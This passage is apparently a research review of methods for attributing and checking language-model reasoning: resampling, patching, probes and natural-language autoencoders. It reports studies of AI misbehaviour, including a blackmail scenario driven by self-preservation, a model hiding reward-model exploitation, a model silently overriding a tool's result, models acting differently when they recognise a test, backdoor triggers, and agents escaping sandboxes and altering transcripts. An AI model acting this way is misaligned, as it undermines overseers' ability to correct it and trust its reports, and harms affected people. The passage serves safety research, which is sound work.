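Keeping the text fixed takes far less computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that removes each sentence of the prompt and the response in turn and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. For a response of 144 sentences and a short prompt, this takes about 150 runs over roughly 600,000 tokens, without generating any new text. On school maths problems, AttriCoT outperformed the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in a perturbation test by at most 15% to 30%,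 depending on the model, though that kind of test suits a method based on removing sentences.

In the ticket example, AttriCoT could link "member" to the sentence about $6, and that sentence to the sum. These links would show a plausible route from the prompt to the answer, but they wouldn't show that a visitor's tickets would cost $36.

### Ideas that come back

A model may repeat a removed idea a few sentences later, so removing it once may not be enough. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text. They apply this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair.

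Some responses that blackmail the executive include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In all four models tested, such statements took only about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the model did, even though a reader might take them as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. Something like self-preservation could still influence the model without appearing in its text.

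The effect of replacing text also depends on where the new text comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns that were handwritten or taken from other responses, the blackmail rate changed little. It changed much more when they inserted similar sentences that the model itself had generated at that point, and a few of these stopped the blackmail entirely. Studies that use artificial edits may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

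### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with hints planted in the prompt. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The measured rate also depends on the grading method, since two methods gave 81.0% and 71.9% for the same model.

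Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still help cause the answer. Macar and colleagues took such reasoning from responses to 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. They placed its opening sentences after the same question without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the text, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted responses.

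A strong hint can also make individual reasoning steps less likely to change the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to make 100 moral judgements, with and without a hint. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the odds of the answer was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. When given the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. Resampling alone can't show whether the model ignored its reasoning or wrote similarly biased reasoning in every continuation.

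### Editing or stopping the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one reasoning step, removed the later steps and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the school maths edits mostly changed numbers while the others changed arguments. But on harder arithmetic, changing only numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases.

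Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. However, a model that checked its reasoning against the question would also reject a false number, and their data can't easily separate these two explanations. A grading model classed between 4% and 89% of the cases where the model recovered as silently ignoring the error, depending on the grading instructions.

Corrupting a step also measures something different from resampling it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted steps on ten questions and let the model rewrite everything that followed. It found that many steps were dispensable, but that even a dispensable step could mislead the model if it contained an error.

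In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after each sentence of reasoning and asked for an answer. They studied only responses where the reasoning had greatly increased the model's confidence. The answer often settled at a single sentence, after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. They call the reasoning after that sentence epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

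Their own corruption test suggests that this claim goes too far. On hard maths problems, they changed half the numbers after the point where gpt-oss-20b had settled on its answer, and the answer still changed in 28% of runs. When they instead removed the later text and changed half the numbers before that point, the answer changed in 73% of runs. The later text clearly mattered less, but it was still part of the model's input, so errors in it could change the answer.

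### What activations can add

Activations can show that a model has information before the model writes it down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through the reasoning. On fairly easy questions, the probes could predict the answer much earlier than another language model could by reading the text. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was much smaller.

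Making the models answer early gave similar results, so the models could also use this information. Stopping generation when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

Patching can test whether a written step affects the answer through the activations at its position. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to follow. At the tokens where the model had named an intermediate result, they inserted activations from a run with a different result and checked whether the final answer changed to match:

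| Change | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Edit the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the written step after layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch a random position after layer 8 | 11.3% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates the causal role of the reasoning. But a patch after layer 8 leaves the old name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still read it, so the patch may instead understate that role. Patching is more useful here for showing where the model uses the step. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, which suggests that later tokens had already read the relevant information by then.

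Like Sakata and colleagues, Jia and Mu found that decoding is easier than steering. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an inserted error, but pushing the activations along a single probe direction didn't change what the model did. Pushing along eight directions changed its behavior in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, likewise found that reasoning and a direct answer can share internal concepts without those concepts causing the answer. They recommend removing the shared concepts and measuring how much the answer's probability falls.

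Gradients can compare how strongly an answer depends on the prompt and on the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a larger share of influence from the reasoning as a sign that the answer depends on it, and a direct route from the prompt to the answer as a warning. This may detect a hint that affects the answer without going through the reasoning, but it could miss one that biases the reasoning first, because the answer would then depend on the reasoning and meet the measure's requirement.

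Admoni and colleagues compared attribution scores for models' answers with those for their later explanations, and the results depended heavily on the attribution method. For Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients, but only 0.18 with LIME, which randomly masks words and fits a simple model to the results. Fine-tuning the model to improve agreement under one method didn't improve it under the other. These scores can help identify explanations that deserve a closer look, but they can't establish why the model gave its answer.

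### Which question to ask

Suppose a model that searches company documents quotes last year's price. The person debugging it wants to know where the number in that response came from, so fixed-response attribution is the right place to start. If the model repeated the number in its reasoning, they have to trace the attribution back through that text. The next step is to remove the suspected passage and generate new responses. If the wrong price normally appears in 30% of responses and removing the passage has no effect, ten correct responses in a row will occur only about 3% of the time.

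Auditors usually want to know whether a decision would change if some detail were different, so the model has to write its reasoning again with that detail changed. Macar and colleagues used this approach to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job candidates. They changed only the name on a résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity, and generated 500 responses for each version. They then resampled once from every sentence and grouped similar sentences across responses, which requires far fewer continuations than testing each sentence separately.

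Sentences that called a candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. A separate regression linked about 77% of the effect of changing the name to differences in the kinds of sentences the model wrote, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. An attribution for the final "no" in one response could give the name almost no credit, even if the name had made the model more likely to write that the candidate was overqualified.

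Predicting behaviour also requires sampling new responses, on prompts like those the model will receive in use. If a model takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 responses, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 responses. Resampling from different points in a response that contains the action can then show where the action became likely, and fixed-response attribution can suggest which parts of the prompt to change first.

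## Where has attribution been useful, and what is used instead?

When a model answers a question from a set of documents, attribution can identify the passage the answer relied on, so a reader can check the answer. Two well-known tools, ContextCite and AT2, learn their scores from how removing text changes the model's output, and they don't need gradients.

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2024, works like this:

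1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences and compute the probability p of the original response, without generating a new one.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

Each sentence's weight is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so 32 runs are often enough even when there are many more sentences than runs. Deleting the sentences one at a time would take one run per sentence.

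Random removal also finds duplicates. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds are 2 if at least one of them remains and −2 if both are gone. Deleting either one alone changes nothing. But across random selections, the average log-odds are 2 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is missing, so its weight is 2 before the penalty. If the log-odds were 2 only when both sentences remained, and −2 otherwise, the averages would be 0 and −2, and the weight would again be 2. The scores therefore identify the relevant sentences but don't show whether the model needs both or only one.

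AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry introduced in 2025, avoids the repeated runs by learning how much to trust each attention head:

score of a passage = Σ θ_h · a_h, with the sum over all heads h

Here a_h is the attention that head h pays to the passage while the model writes the response, and θ_h is a learned weight. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of these weights. The researchers train the weights once per model to predict the effects of removing text. Scoring a new response then takes only one forward pass, and they report that the scores are about as good as those computed by removing text many times. They also used AT2 to cut less important passages from the documents, which improved the model's answers.

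A much simpler method, comparing the wording of sentences, can do better when the aim is only to find a source. In Tang and colleagues' tests on agents' conversations, it found twice as many of the original sources as one pass of attention with learned weights. Similar wording doesn't show that the model used a passage, but that may not matter to a reader who only wants to check a claim.

### Choosing text to train on

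Developers often teach a model to reason by having it imitate long reasoning texts, many of which are repetitive. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses Integrated Gradients to decide which parts are worth imitating. It scores each token's influence on the final answer, then measures the overall size of the scores in each segment and how consistently they have the same sign. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 are fully consistent, for example, while 3, −2 and 1 are mixed.

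The method computes the training loss only on segments with large but somewhat mixed scores, which the paper takes as a sign of reflection rather than shallow reasoning. Across several models and datasets, this improved accuracy and made responses more efficient.

This can work even if the attribution isn't faithful, because the scores only have to select text that is good to learn from. To credit the gain to attribution, we would have to compare attribution-based selection with a simpler filter, such as removing repeated sentences or choosing segments at random.

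### Investigating unwanted behaviour

Anthropic used a feature graph in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In automated tests, the model had sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one such case, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

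The graph showed an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model processed the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature was active at the tool's result. Both features contributed to the model's answer, but the first contributed more. So the model had apparently computed an answer before calling the tool, and then relied more on that answer than on the tool's result.

The auditors had already reached this explanation with the language-based method described below, and used the graph to check it. They could also test it by changing the prompt to a problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should then report the tool's wrong result.

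In another audit, a simpler intervention was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Adding or subtracting such a difference is called steering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. They also warn that side effects of the steering are hard to rule out.

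Some major investigations have used neither attribution nor steering. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. METR also found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

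Activations would have been useful as evidence the agents hadn't edited, but METR couldn't run the main model involved. Henry acknowledges that even with access, methods for explaining such long episodes are still immature.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can train a linear probe to detect it. Training requires labelled examples, but running the probe takes very little compute, only one dot product per activation. Researchers can use it to flag a problem without identifying what caused the output.

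In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 post, Kramár and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect prompts with harmful intent. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of data they hadn't been trained on. Probes limited to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. The team had hoped such probes would generalize better, because a classifier built from a few readable features should rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

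Results on removing knowledge from a model were similarly poor, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that, in his team's experience, SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but work less well than probes and steering when the concept is known in advance.

More recent work uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating, and probes that can detect it in real time. That could be enough to stop an agent, but finding which part of the task or the training led it to cheat takes further work. The signal also may not be what causes the cheating.

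### Neurons as detectors and controls

Single neurons might be an alternative that takes less work, because they need neither labelled examples nor a second model. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open-weight models in their second post. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and J-lens readings of what they add to the output.

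| Use | How neurons compared |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering a model's behaviour | About as well as trained methods |

The detection result makes neurons most attractive when there are few labelled examples. For steering, the vector a neuron adds is available without any training.

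Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Researchers had given the fine-tuned models hidden behaviours, such as a harmful response to a secret trigger, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours from the weights. An attribution for one response can't reveal a hidden behaviour unless someone already has a prompt that produces it.

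They then examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could score low on questions about the topic and still contain the facts. In the methods that generalized, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes the model's behaviour.

### Describing an activation in words

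A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes a different approach and translates an activation into a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training repeats this loop:

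1. Take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer of the model as it processes some text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description z into an estimate ĥ(z).
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², using reinforcement learning.
5. Train the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that still gave good reconstructions. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but may bias them toward what Claude thinks a model's thoughts should look like.

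The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.70. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

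### What the descriptions found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This led them to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with responses still in the original language. The main cause was in the training data, whereas attribution to the prompt might have pointed to "vodka" or other weak cues.

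The team also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions clearly mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

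With 50 descriptions per response, the method is sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by accident, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The measure did move in the expected direction when the team made prompts more realistic or steered the model toward or away from test awareness. So it is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often test awareness occurs. It can also miss awareness, as on a blackmail test where it found less than the model's responses openly expressed, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

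A more demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They had also taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the root cause:

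| What the auditor could search | Did an NLA help? | Did an SAE help? |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Yes, it could find the root cause | No |
| All the training data | Yes, it succeeded more often | No |
| Only the early training text, including the fictional study | No, searching the text worked well by itself | No |

The last row shows that a simple method can work well when the right data is available. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect a behaviour such as adding chocolate to the idea of exploiting a reward model. The SAE produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for that broader idea. Even when the NLA helped, it didn't significantly increase the number of strange behaviours the auditor found.

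This result is harder to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. When a description named the study, the name could have come from those weights rather than from the activation. An auditor can use the clue either way, but it may not show what the model was representing at that moment.

### Why a description is not an attribution

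The descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce that rate. One description of a text about Korean history named a source the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These checks cover only claims about the text, since nobody can check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

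Even an accurate description lacks the target, reference input and amounts that an attribution is supposed to provide. On the Mary prompt, a description might mention a shop, a gift and a repeated name without indicating how much each raised the logit of "Mary". It also doesn't show which earlier tokens put that information into the activation, or whether any later layer used it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test whether the described content matters by editing the description. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references in a description to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. When they instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, the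 rhyme didn't change. The first result shows that the edited direction can influence the rhyme, but neither result shows how much of the original choice came from it.

Computation is another limit. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description has about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 5,000-token response means generating about 2.5 million tokens. The team considers texts of more than about 10,000 tokens impractical to describe in full. Probes need far less computation for continuous monitoring, but descriptions are more useful when an auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

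### Why laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the progress of that work, including their own. They cite the persistent errors of SAEs, the self-repair that complicates patching, and the added difficulty of studying models that sample long texts and use tools. They spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but say they learned little about whether SAEs were useful until they tried them on practical tasks.

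Their new approach is to choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. They want their work to be useful within about ten years. They still consider full reverse-engineering reasonable to pursue, but think an additional researcher will usually achieve more with the practical approach.

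Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main goal had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main areas are finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

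One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to how a model reaches its answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, methods that trace influence from one written sentence to the next will miss more of it.

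Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks that Claude and other AI systems directed at real people and systems. These investigations often depend on finding which details of the situation drove the model's decision, which is an attribution question. Attribution is therefore still needed, but the change of priorities favours methods that work on real incidents over complete maps of small tasks.

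### The case for full mechanisms

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity drives the most important scientific work, and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability research has extra overhead but must compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, so the work that continues is whatever scores well on a task, even if it explains little.

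Cammarata argues that the outlook for finding mechanisms has improved because, if neurons are readable, researchers can study the network directly and have AI agents run many experiments on it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in this work while OpenAI was discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it.

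Readable neurons would remove some of the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues list, especially the need for an SAE with its reconstruction errors, but self-repair would remain and long, branching responses would be no easier to analyse. AI agents could make the many experiments that such analysis requires easier to run, but people would still have to check whether the resulting explanations predict anything new.

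Mechanisms may also reveal problems that other methods miss. A probe needs examples of the problem, and a description can include only what the verbalizer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't state its own trigger, even though mechanistic methods can detect it. An attribution for an ordinary response wouldn't reveal the trigger either, because the trigger isn't in the prompt.
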